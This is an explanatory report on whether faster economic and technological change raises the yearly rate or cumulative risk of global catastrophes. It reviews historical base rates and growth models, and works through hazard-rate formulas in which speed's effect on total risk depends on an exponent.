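# Does faster technological change make rare catastrophes more frequent?

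## The argument and the terms it uses

For most of their existence humans lived as foragers, and their tools, numbers and wealth changed too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime. Change sped up with farming, much more with factories, and again with computers. Some writers argue that if a modern society changes as much in decades as an ancient one did in millennia, it should also meet disasters more often. They conclude that anyone who estimates the risk of new technologies from the long record of plagues, eruptions and asteroid strikes will get too low a figure. Other writers agree that change has sped up but reject this conclusion about risk.

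In this report, a catastrophe is an event that kills at least 1 percent of the world's people within a decade, unless a particular study uses a different threshold. At today's population, that means more than 80 million deaths. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. No existential catastrophe has occurred, though several catastrophes have, so counts of past disasters can inform estimates of extinction risk only by extrapolation.

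Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The pace of change in human societies has risen greatly, from foraging to farming to industry to computing.
2. Catastrophes scale with the amount of change that a society goes through, and not with the number of years that pass.
3. People should therefore expect more catastrophes per year now than in slower ages.
4. Base rates from those slower ages therefore understate the present risk.

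The argument depends mostly on step 2, which replaces the calendar with a change-based clock. Such a clock measures history by the amount of change, for example by counting doublings of world output. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, describes one in *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*. He notes that world output has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900. If each doubling brings the same number of catastrophes, the 120-odd years since 1900 should contain as many as the nineteen centuries before them, or roughly sixteen times as many per year. Steinhardt leaves the choice of clock open, and he doubts that his own data fit this one.

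To write the same step in symbols, let $A$ stand for the amount of change so far and $c$ for the number of catastrophes per unit of change. The yearly rate is then $c$ multiplied by the speed at which $A$ grows. Step 3 follows if $c$ stays roughly constant, or if it falls more slowly than change speeds up. But if every doubling of output became ten times safer while doublings came ten times as often, the yearly rate would stay the same.

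Two separate reasons support something like step 2. In the first, each new technology or social arrangement is a draw from an urn that contains a few very bad balls, so a society that draws ten times as often should expect a bad ball ten times as often. The second is that people need time to notice a problem, understand it and build safeguards. If the next change arrives before they have finished, each change becomes more dangerous than it would have been at a slower pace. This would raise $c$, although the argument doesn't strictly need $c$ to rise.

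### Where versions of it appear

Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *The Black Swan* contains the best-known statement of this kind. Taleb uses "Black Swan" for an event that lies outside regular expectations, has an extreme impact, and looks explainable only afterwards. Taleb (2007) writes in *Prologue to The Black Swan* that "the effect of these Black Swans has been increasing" since the Pleistocene ended some ten thousand years ago, and that the increase began to accelerate during the industrial revolution as the world grew more complicated. He makes no claim there about their number. His category also includes welcome surprises, such as scientific discoveries and the spread of the internet. In a footnote to *On the Plumage of Birds*, his own copy of the same prologue, Taleb attributes the increase to modern life having more feedback loops, in which events cause further events and information travels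 fast enough to produce worldwide "winner-take-all effects". Another footnote defines a Black Swan relative to what an observer knows, so the attacks of September 11, 2001 were one for the victims but not for the attackers. This definition makes the claim hard to test by counting events.

Lester Brown, the environmental analyst who founded the Earth Policy Institute, based his argument on reaction time. In his 2001 chapter on "the acceleration of history", published in the institute's *The Economy and the Earth*, he gave examples of faster change, such as the world economy growing more in 2000 than in the whole nineteenth century. He asked whether such change was beginning to exceed the capacity of social institutions to cope, especially where many countries must agree before anyone can act, as with ocean fisheries or the climate. He closed with a line from H. G. Wells: "Human history becomes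 more and more a race between education and catastrophe." Much of his evidence concerns falling water tables, collapsing fisheries and new infectious diseases, which are serious harms but mostly well below the 1 percent line.

More recent versions of the argument concern artificial intelligence. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a 2024 entry in the research group's catalogue of arguments about existential risk, compares the situation to a car's stopping distance: perfect brakes do not help a driver who has no time to press them. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid progress in AI could quickly bring a series of destructive technologies, such as bioweapons and drone swarms, and unsettled legal and ethical questions. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* is much more modest. It has two premises, that AI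 will probably bring rapid and dramatic change and that such change is difficult to steer, and concludes only that a very bad outcome is possible. Alex Flint's *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* relies more directly on history, arguing that quick increases in human power have raised existential risk before.

### Hazard rates, base rates, cumulative risk and heavy tails

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a hazard rate of 2 percent a year, about 20 out of 1,000 worlds that have not had a catastrophe by the start of a year will have one during that year.

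A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened, used as a first estimate of how often it will happen. Steinhardt counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 percent of humanity within a decade, which gives a base rate of about 2 percent a year. Because this figure is an average, it can hide a trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true hazard rate was 1 percent a year for four centuries and 6 percent a year for the next century. The average over the five centuries is still 2 percent, so a forecaster who used it for the following year would underestimate the risk by a factor of three. This is the kind of error alleged in step 4 of the argument.

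Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over a whole period. If the total is $H$, the probability of at least one catastrophe in that period is $1 - e^{-H}$. A hazard rate of 2 percent a year for 50 years gives $H = 1$ and a probability of 63 percent. The probability is below 100 percent because $H$ counts every year's hazard in full, even though a catastrophe may already have happened by then.

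In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the same quantities to existential catastrophe, which can happen only once, and add up the hazard rate over the entire future. With any constant hazard rate above zero, the total is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero. A civilization has some chance of surviving forever only if its hazard rate falls fast enough to keep the total finite.

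A heavy-tailed distribution is one in which a few extreme events account for most of the total harm. Human height, the usual contrast, is not heavy-tailed. In *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (Sense About Science USA, 2015), the writer, a teacher, would bet a house that no student taller than seven feet six inches will ever walk into the classroom, but nobody could safely make a similar bet about the size of the next war. Terrorism is also heavy-tailed. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) reports that the attacks of September 11 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest terrorist event.

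Steinhardt finds that, among catastrophes that kill more than 1 percent of humanity, frequency falls roughly in proportion to severity. Events that kill a tenth of humanity have around a 0.2 percent chance of happening each year, compared with 2 percent for events that kill a hundredth. Since the rarer events also kill ten times as many people, they add about as much to the expected death toll as the more common ones. At 0.2 percent a year, there is an 82 percent chance that a century passes without such an event, so a quiet century is only weak evidence that the danger has gone. Nor does a single terrible decade give much reason to think the danger has grown.

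### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Catastrophes are becoming more frequent" can mean at least two things, and people often confuse both with claims about severity or eventual survival.

- **More catastrophes per year.** The hazard rate, measured by the calendar, has gone up. This is step 3 of the argument.
- **More catastrophes per unit of change.** Each doubling of output, or each new technology, is more dangerous than earlier ones were.
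- **A higher chance that one ever happens.** The cumulative risk over the whole future has gone up. This claim matters most for existential catastrophe, where a single event is final.
- **Worse catastrophes when they happen.** The typical or the largest death toll has gone up, whatever the frequency.

The yearly rate of catastrophe can rise while the chance that one ever happens stays the same. For example, two hypothetical societies must each double their output ten times before they reach a technology that makes them permanently safe. Each doubling carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. One society doubles its output once a century and the other once a decade.

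| | Slow society | Fast society |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard per doubling | 1% | 1% |
| Hazard rate per year | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Years until safety | 1,000 | 100 |
| Cumulative risk | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a catastrophe ever happens | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The fast society has ten times the yearly hazard for a tenth of the time, so the total risk is 9.5 percent in both societies. People in the fast society still have a reason to mind the speed, because they face all of that risk in the first hundred years. People in the slow society face 1 percent over the same period, and their descendants face the rest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the related point that concern for the short term can motivate slower technological progress.

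The example assumes a fixed danger per doubling and a safe end point, and other assumptions give other answers. If the danger comes from time spent at each level of technology (state risk) and not from each advance (step risk), faster change can lower the total risk. Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) write in the abstract of their working paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, that acceleration may raise the hazard rate in the short run but will typically lower the chance that an existential catastrophe ever occurs. Their argument relies partly on richer societies choosing to spend more on safety. The slides from 2025 include a case with the opposite result, in which technology speeds up while safety policy improves on a fixed timetable, and the cumulative risk rises from a finite total to an infinite one.

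Severity can also rise while frequency falls. In *The Black Swan*, Taleb thought that bank mergers had made financial crises less likely but more global and more damaging when they occurred. A historian who counted only bank failures would have recorded an improvement. Severity and frequency are harder to separate for mass deaths, because the definition of a catastrophe includes a threshold. If wars and epidemics came no more often than before but each killed twice as large a share of humanity, more of them would cross the 1 percent threshold, and the number of catastrophes per year would rise.

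### The main objections

Critics have attacked nearly every step:

- Output, population and technology give different change-based clocks, and none of them obviously measures the kind of change that kills people.
- The historical counts do not clearly rise: Steinhardt finds a roughly constant rate from 1500 to 1900 and an unusually calm period since the 1950s.
- The increase that does appear in the records between 1850 and 1950 may be reporting bias, meaning that people recorded disasters better and not that more of them happened.
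- Societies have developed a great many technologies, and by Steinhardt's reckoning none has yet caused a catastrophe at the 1 percent level, so novelty alone cannot push the risk far above its base rate.
- Technology also protects people, as better food production and storage plausibly did against famine.
- Faster change may speed up the detection of dangers and the response to them, a counterargument that AI Impacts lists against its own version.
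- A higher hazard rate per year need not mean a higher cumulative risk, if a society passes through the dangerous period sooner.
- Nobody has observed an existential catastrophe, so the claim that past leaps in human power raised existential risk already presupposes a judgement about which technologies are dangerous.

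## Growth records: how much the pace of change has increased

The world economy grows far faster today than it did under farming or foraging. Holden Karnofsky treats this as undisputed in *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, but leaves open whether growth has been speeding up all along or jumped to a new level with the Industrial Revolution. This matters for step 4 of the argument, the claim that old base rates understate the present risk. If growth jumped and then held steady, the disaster record of the past century is still a fair guide to the next few decades, but if growth keeps accelerating, even that record is out of date.

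### A sequence of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson thinks growth has come in jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted a small number of exponential curves, which he calls "modes", to 54 estimates of world output over the last two million years. Within each mode, output doubles at a fixed interval.

| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Doublings of output it produced |
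|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 |

Hanson first tried simply adding exponentials together, choosing the curves that made the squared errors (in logarithms) as small as possible. He needed four of them, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 58-year curve matches no obvious period of history and seems to be there only to smooth the passage from farming to industry. So he replaced the sum with a more flexible formula, in which $x$ is the output of the old mode and $y$ that of the new one:

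$$C(x,y) = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

With $a = 1$ this is an ordinary sum. A very large $a$ makes the economy switch abruptly to whichever mode is bigger, and a value near zero makes the takeover very slow. The best fit had $a = 2.4$ for the arrival of farming and $a = 0.094$ for the arrival of industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while industry made farms more productive and farms freed workers for industry.

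The world economy has never sustained growth fast enough to double every 6.3 years. Hanson put the actual doubling time around the year 2000 at roughly 15 years, and took this as a sign that the transition to industry was only half complete. His formula implies growth of nearly 6 percent a year by 2020. According to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is less than 4 percent a year. Differences in data explain some of the gap between these rates. Hanson used a series from the economic historian Brad DeLong, and DeLong (1998) had "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied output per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four, to allow for goods that did not exist before. That adjustment adds about 0.7 percentage points a year over two centuries, which is not enough to close the gap.

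A doubling time of 15 to 20 years is therefore a safer figure for the industrial era. By that figure, growth sped up about 250-fold between foraging and farming, and about 50-fold between farming and the present.

Hanson also extrapolated to the next growth mode. If it outpaces industry by as much as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors, the economy would double every week or two, and he thought the change might come within a century. In the abstract of a later version, he put the doubling time in days and called the evidence weak. That evidence consists of two or three past transitions, and one of his rules for dating the next transition gave 1976 or 1996. He tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The plain sum of exponentials then forecast 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, but the formula he preferred forecast only 22-fold.

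### One accelerating curve

Other economists see a single process that feeds on itself. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model from two assumptions. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology grows in proportion to the number of people. Population, for its part, rises until people are back at subsistence, so it always sits at the level that current technology can feed. Writing $p$ for population, $g$ for inventiveness per person and $\alpha$ for the exponent on labour in production, the two assumptions combine into

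$$\frac{\dot p}{p} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\, p$$

In Kremer's model, the growth rate of population rises with population, because more people produce more ideas, which make it possible to feed more people. In his table, the annual growth rate rises from 0.0003 percent a million years ago to 0.03 percent around 5000 BC, 0.25 percent around 1500 and 2 percent in the 1960s. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another, and found that those that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison gives the model some support that doesn't depend on the long-run growth record.

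A more general version of the equation has a growth rate of $s y^B$, where $y$ is population or output. With $B = 0$, growth is exponential and the doubling time is constant. Kremer's model has $B = 1$. Any $B$ above zero makes each doubling shorter than the last, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of population data, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026.

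Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, added random shocks to the equation and fitted it to world output since 10,000 BC. He estimated $B$ at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of the economy raises the growth rate by about 46 percent, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. Simpler curve-fitting in AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives an equivalent exponent of 0.5 to 0.75. The median year in which Roodman's model reaches infinite output is 2047.

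He doesn't expect that to happen. He takes the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out, and that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. In one simulation he let economic activity use up natural resources, and output shot upward and then collapsed to zero. The collapse follows from the assumption about resources, so it isn't evidence that a real one is coming, but it shows that the same feedback that drives growth can also lead to collapse.

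If each doubling of output carries a fixed risk of catastrophe, the two readings give different forecasts. On Hanson's account, the yearly risk stays level during each growth mode and jumps when the next begins. On Roodman's curve, it rises by 46 percent with every doubling.

### How much weight the ancient data can bear

Telling a long-run acceleration from a one-off transition requires knowing how fast population and output grew before about 1700, and nobody knows this well. Ben Garfinkel studied the question in what he calls a hobby project. His *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) describes most premodern growth data as "extremely unreliable". As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He is confident that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution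 but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well.

Others who have used the data share his low opinion of them. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six long-run population series and describes the method behind all of them as broadly "educated guess-work". Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*, admits that the figures for foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor". One of his two estimates for the period before 10,000 BC puts the human population at half a million. Roodman checked the calculation behind it and found that the stated density and land area multiply to almost ten million.

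DeLong derived early output from population growth, using a relationship between the two that held from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War. The output figures are therefore not separate evidence from the population figures, and a curve of world output before modern times largely reflects guesses about population.

Changing one figure in Kremer's population table by 50 percent turns an apparent acceleration in growth into a slowdown. The table has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,140 years after it. If the true figure for AD 1 was 255 million, 50 percent higher, the doubling times become 1,670 and 2,040 years. A standard error range for that date, which Roodman quotes, is plus or minus 75 percent. Growth is also uneven in the table's own figures. Population grows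 by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 200 BC, but by less than 0.06 percent a year in each period from AD 1 to 800.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied at length under Garfinkel's essay, accepted most of this but still preferred continuous acceleration. He argued that three separate exponentials have more adjustable parameters than one curve and so should fit better, yet they fit the comparatively good data since 1500 badly. He added that people consider separate modes mainly because of a traditional sense that there were two great revolutions, which he thought was no better founded than the guesses Garfinkel rejects. In the same discussion, Garfinkel did not much favour neat exponentials either. Among the alternatives to the accelerating curve, he thought it most likely that growth in each early era was messy, with a rough upper limit on its rate.

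Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth is proportional to size ($B = 1$), whereas any $B$ above zero means acceleration without limit. Roodman's own estimate of $B$ changes little when he alters the ancient data. Scaling all the early figures down or up by their stated uncertainty shifts it only to 0.49 or 0.62. But this test moves all the ancient figures in the same direction, and errors that differ from one date to the next could change the estimate more. His model also fits poorly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was progressively higher within the range the model predicted, and from 1960 onward it was progressively lower. Roodman grants that accelerations may come in episodes, and that all of them may already have happened.

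The growth records therefore support the first step of the argument, but only in a limited form. Growth since the Industrial Revolution has been many times faster than any sustained growth before it, and no plausible error in the ancient figures could reverse that. The data cannot show whether growth was already accelerating in 500 BC or AD 1200.

### Lists of major events

Some authors measure acceleration by the spacing of historical turning points instead of economic data. According to Roodman, the French writer François Meyer identified four upswings in human development in 1947: 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and 1750. The gaps between them are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each roughly 40 percent as long as the one before. If that pattern continued, a fifth upswing would fall around 2010 and the dates would converge on a point before 2200. Ray Kurzweil, Theodore Modis and David LePoire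 have published longer lists, which reach back to the beginnings of life or further, and their turning points also get closer together towards the present.

A list of historical events depends on what its compiler counts as one event, and people divide the recent past more finely than the distant past. The mastery of fire may have taken tens of thousands of years and many separate discoveries, but it is listed as a single event, as are the transistor, the personal computer and the web. Christiano similarly argues that the story of the agricultural revolution seems simple only because it happened so long ago that nearly all the details have been lost.

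This habit alone is enough to produce the pattern. Suppose someone lists three events from the last hundred years, three from the nine hundred years before that, and three from the nine thousand before that. The gaps between events will shrink about tenfold from each period to the next, and a plot of gap against age on logarithmic axes will be close to a straight line, even if important events happened at a constant rate throughout. Someone who followed the same rule in the year 1200 would have found that events became more frequent as they approached 1200.

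Pooling many authors' lists doesn't help, because the authors all look back from the present. A fair test would require deciding in advance what counts as an event and applying that rule with equal effort to every century, which the surviving evidence makes close to impossible for prehistory. Graphs of economic growth can have a milder version of this problem when they measure time backwards from a chosen date. Hanson's main graph counts years before 2050, a date he admits is somewhat arbitrary, so he drew a second graph of growth rate against the size of the economy, which needs no such date.

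### Signs of slowing since the 1960s

Whatever happened before 1900, the speed-up is hard to find in recent decades. World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s. It is now about 1 percent, and Roodman reports that even the United Nations' high projection has it falling to 0.7 percent by 2100. A comment in the online discussion *Hyperbolic growth* puts world economic growth at around 6 percent in 1965 and about 3.5 percent after the economy had doubled three more times. Single years are a weak basis for comparison, but the drop agrees with the decline Roodman finds after 1960. At those rates, the economy's doubling time has lengthened from about 12 years to about 20, whereas accelerating growth would have shortened it.

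The pace of growth has changed little in the richest economies. American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, at similar rates as railways, electricity and computers spread. The economist Robert Gordon argues that American productivity growth has even been slower since about 1970.

Sustaining even this pace has taken more and more research. Roodman cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, based on American data, which implies that each time productivity doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes more than eight times as much research effort. Growth has stayed fairly steady because the number of researchers has risen so much, but that rise probably can't continue as populations level off.

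That doesn't prove the acceleration is over. The Roots of Progress points out that research has been getting harder for as long as anyone can tell, including in the decades of fastest growth, so that alone can't explain a slowdown. In Roodman's illustrative model, output could settle at a stable level only if returns to research fell far more steeply than Bloom's data indicate. The exponent for the effect of existing technology on new technology would have to be below −9, and he gets about −3 from those data. In a popular article for Open Philanthropy, Roodman also notes that keeping up with Moore's law in computer chips is getting more expensive, but that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation.

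Artificial intelligence is the usual candidate for causing the next burst of growth. In the standard models, growth stopped accelerating partly because richer people no longer had more children, so higher output no longer led to more inventors. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* explains how AI could restore this feedback. If machines can do the work of people, output can be invested in more machines, which produce more output. This is a theoretical prediction, and growth data up to 2019 show no sign of it.

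### What each clock would imply for risk

If the danger per unit of change has stayed constant, the yearly risk is proportional to the pace of change. The estimate of how much that risk has changed then depends almost entirely on how we measure the pace.

| Clock | Recorded pace | Implied yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of world output | Every 900 years under farming; every 15 to 20 years in recent decades | About fifty times the farming-era level, with no clear rise since the 1960s |
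| Growth of world population | 0.06% a year after AD 1; 2% in the 1960s; about 1% now | Peaked in the 1960s and has halved since |
| US output per person | 1.7% a year since 1820 | Level for two centuries |
| Doublings of scientific journals | Every 30 years from 1650 to 1750; every 15 years after that | Doubled around 1750, then level |
| Number of important discoveries | Doubles every 20 years | Rises 32-fold each century |
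| Doublings of computer hardware | Every one to two years in the late twentieth century | About ten times as many steps a year as output, for dangers that come from computing |

The figures for journals, discoveries and hardware come from Hanson's paper, which compiled them from other authors in the late 1990s. They describe that period and shouldn't be applied to the years since.

The clocks in the table differ partly because they count different things. The discovery clock counts new discoveries, while most of the others count doublings, and these counts diverge when growth is exponential. If the number of important discoveries doubles every twenty years, every century has five doublings, but each has 32 times as many discoveries as the century before. The urn story, in which every new technology is a draw that might turn out badly, seems to call for counting technologies. It therefore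 implies a steep and continuing rise in risk, unless each new discovery is much less dangerous than earlier ones. Counting doublings rests on the milder assumption that a tenth steam engine matters less than the first, but there is little direct evidence for either assumption.

Output also mixes two kinds of change. When a poor country builds power stations of a type that rich countries have had for fifty years, world output rises quickly but no new technology has appeared. Roodman separates this catch-up growth from growth at the frontier, where new technologies appear. If the danger lies in novelty, only frontier growth counts. American output per person is a rough measure of it, and by that measure the yearly risk stopped rising around 1820. Catch-up growth counts too if the danger lies in how many people and governments possess a powerful technology, and change in the second half of the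 twentieth century then looks much faster.

Computing power has grown so much faster than output because it measures the capacity of only one input, and an economy needs many others that improve slowly. Hanson observes that sectors growing much faster than the whole economy nearly always slow down once the economy's size begins to limit them. On rare occasions, such a sector becomes large enough to speed up growth in the rest of the economy. In Christiano's example of how this might happen with AI, an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth by the time it made up a tenth of output, and about 10 points a year or two later. Until then, computing power could double many times while output grew little. Records of computing power also begin only in the twentieth century, so they can't be compared with the record of plagues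 and famines, and a forecaster who uses them has no long base rate to correct.

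## Models in which the danger depends on technology and its speed

Growth records measure how fast societies have changed, but forecasting catastrophes from them also requires a view on where the danger comes from. If each advance brings its own danger, faster progress makes that danger arrive sooner, but if danger builds up for as long as dangerous technologies exist, faster progress may get people past it sooner. In simple models that make this difference exact, speed raises the total risk only under a fairly specific condition.

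### A fixed danger per doubling

In the simplest model, which follows step 2 of the argument literally, every doubling of world output carries the same chance of catastrophe, set here at 1 percent only to make the arithmetic easy. The yearly chance is then about 1 percent divided by the number of years a doubling takes. The table uses Hanson's doubling times for foraging and farming, and 15 to 20 years for the recent past.

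| Way of life | Years per doubling | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Doublings | Chance over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 | 1 in 22 million | 8.9 | 9% |
| Farming | 909 | 1 in 91,000 | 7.6 | 7% |
| Industry since 1900 | 15 to 20 | 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 2,000 | about 6 | 6% |

The yearly chance of catastrophe today is more than ten thousand times what it was for foragers, but the total risk is similar in all three periods because they contain similar numbers of doublings. Foragers went through only about nine doublings in two million years. Even if each doubling carried a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, they would have had a 63 percent chance of getting through all nine, so their survival is weak evidence about the danger of the next doubling.

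The weak point is the assumption that every doubling of output carries the same 1 percent risk. Foragers doubled their output mostly by becoming more numerous, and it is hard to see why that should be exactly as dangerous as a doubling that brings reactors and synthetic viruses.

### State risk, step risk and the urn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two ways technology can endanger a society. State risk builds up for as long as the society stays in a certain condition, while step risk comes from the move to a new one. Nuclear weapons have carried both. Shovelain and Turchin (2018) recall in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe* that before the first atomic test, scientists considered whether the explosion would set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. That step risk was over within moments of the explosion, but the arsenals that followed have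 carried a state risk every year since.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black one ruins the civilization that draws it unless that civilization has taken unusual precautions. Bostrom defines ruin as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than 50 percent lasting over a decade. This threshold is far above the 1 percent line.

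If a fraction $b$ of the balls is black and the draws are independent, the chance of surviving $n$ draws is $(1-b)^n$, however long the draws take. With one black ball in a thousand, a hundred draws carry a 9.5 percent risk over a decade or a century.

One objection is that draws are not independent, because some inventions protect against others. For example, a good enough vaccine turns an engineered virus from a black ball into a grey one. Bostrom allows for this in his thought experiment about an easy way to make nuclear explosives, where the danger begins with the discovery and ends once people can afford adequate protection.

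Drawing faster can be safer when some inventions protect against others. Suppose an urn of ten balls contains one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw five at once and then the other five, this happens only 28 percent of the time, because the two often come out together. Speed can help even when the order is fixed. If the antidote comes twenty draws after the black ball, people are exposed for twenty years at one draw a year, but for only two years at ten draws a year.

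This reasoning assumes that an antidote exists, that research on it speeds up as much as everything else, and that the black ball doesn't do its damage immediately. Inventions can also make one another more dangerous. Shovelain and Turchin cite David Manheim's suggestion that enough grey balls together could cause an existential catastrophe, even without a black ball.

### How speed enters the total

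Trammell and Aschenbrenner give these intuitions a common form. Let $A$ be the level of technology, $v$ the speed at which it rises, and $h$ the hazard rate. A society moving at speed $v$ spends $1/v$ years on each unit of technology, so one can find the cumulative risk $H$ by adding over levels of technology instead of over years:

$$H = \int h\,dt = \int \frac{h}{v}\,dA$$

The two integrals are equal as long as technology keeps rising, so that society passes through each level exactly once. Under pure state risk, $h$ depends only on $A$, so a higher speed makes $h/v$ smaller at every level and lowers the total. The hazard rate at each level is unchanged, but society spends less time there.

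To include step risk, let the hazard rate also depend on speed:

$$h = d(A)\,v^{\zeta} \qquad\text{so that}\qquad H = \int d(A)\,v^{\zeta-1}\,dA$$

Here $d(A)$ is the danger specific to each level of technology, and the exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard rate responds to speed. If society moves through the same levels of technology $m$ times as fast, the hazard rate at each level rises by a factor of $m^{\zeta}$ and the time spent there falls by a factor of $m$. Cumulative risk therefore changes by a factor of $m^{\zeta-1}$. Acceleration lowers cumulative risk if $\zeta$ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if $\zeta$ equals 1, and raises it if $\zeta$ is above 1.

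For example, suppose a stretch of progress would take 100 years at the old speed, with a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year and a cumulative risk of 0.1. Now suppose society speeds up and covers the same stretch in 10 years.

| | Years | Yearly hazard | Multiple of the old hazard | Cumulative risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old speed | 100 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Ten times as fast, $\zeta = 0$ | 10 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
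| Ten times as fast, $\zeta = 1$ | 10 | 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Ten times as fast, $\zeta = 2$ | 10 | 10% | 100 | 1.0 | 63% |

Values of $\zeta$ between 0 and 1 are the easiest to misread. At $\zeta = 0.5$, the yearly hazard roughly triples, while cumulative risk falls to about a third of what it was. People living through those ten years would correctly notice that their world had become more dangerous, but slower progress would not have improved their civilization's chance of survival.

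Faster technological change therefore brings more catastrophes per year if $\zeta$ is above zero, but it makes a catastrophe more likely over the whole course of progress only if $\zeta$ is above 1. The claim that speed makes rare catastrophes more frequent requires a much weaker assumption than an argument for slowing down.

A fixed danger per doubling is the case of the formula where $\zeta = 1$ and $d(A)$ is proportional to $1/A$. Anyone who assumes it has therefore already assumed that speed does not affect the total danger. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the economist Chad Jones makes essentially the same assumption in his "Russian roulette" model of dangerous research (2016) and in his later model of AI risk.

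The choice between clocks matters less here than it did for the growth records. Measuring technology by discoveries instead of output changes $d(A)$ but not $\zeta$, because a society that makes the same technological progress in a tenth of the time is ten times as fast by either measure.

### What would put zeta above or below 1

Independent draws from an urn give $\zeta = 1$, because ten times as many draws a year bring ten times the yearly hazard. The value is lower only if making several draws at once reduces the hazard per draw, as when a danger and its antidote come out together.

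$\zeta$ can exceed 1 only if experiments are more dangerous when run at the same time than one after another. Suppose the danger comes from harmful interactions between pairs of technologies that are both still new. Ten times as many new technologies a year make about a hundred times as many pairs, so the hazard rate grows with the square of speed and $\zeta$ is 2. Competition for resources could have a similar effect. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms that spend more on speed have less left for safety, so each advance becomes more dangerous as the race speeds up.

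The idea that people need time to notice a problem and respond also suggests a value above 1. The urn does not, although both support the claim that faster societies have more catastrophes per year. The urn alone gives no reason to expect a slower society to be safer in the end, unless that society stops drawing or gets better at choosing.

### When both kinds of risk are present

Most dangerous technologies probably carry both state risk and step risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, adds the two in a model of AI development. State hazard accrues per month at each level of capability, and step hazard accrues per unit of capability gained. Without any gain in safety knowledge, slowing down raises total state hazard and leaves total step hazard unchanged. During a complete pause, only state hazard accrues.

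In this version, therefore, speed by itself cannot raise cumulative risk. Any case for slowing down must rest on what people do with the extra time, such as safety research. This result depends on the assumption that step risk has an exponent of exactly 1.

If the exponent for step risk is higher, there is a safest speed. Call the cumulative state risk over some stretch $s$ and the cumulative step risk $k$, both at the present speed. At $m$ times that speed, the total is

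$$H = \frac{s}{m} + k\,m^{\zeta-1}$$

The first term falls with speed and the second rises. For $\zeta = 2$, the total is lowest at $m = \sqrt{s/k}$. Suppose $s$ is 0.08 and $k$ is 0.02:

| Speed | State risk | Step risk | Cumulative risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the present speed | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 16% |
| Present speed | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Twice the present speed | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 8% |
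| Ten times the present speed | 0.008 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 19% |

With these numbers, a society should speed up, but only twofold. If $s$ and $k$ changed places, it should halve its speed.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe such a trade-off in the December 2025 rewrite of their paper. They hold that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on that version by the business newsletter 2PM, the safest rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM itself claims that slower progress is safer only "under extremely narrow conditions", but the model doesn't support that. The conditions are an exponent above 1 and a present speed above the safest one, and nobody knows the quantities that determine whether they are narrow.

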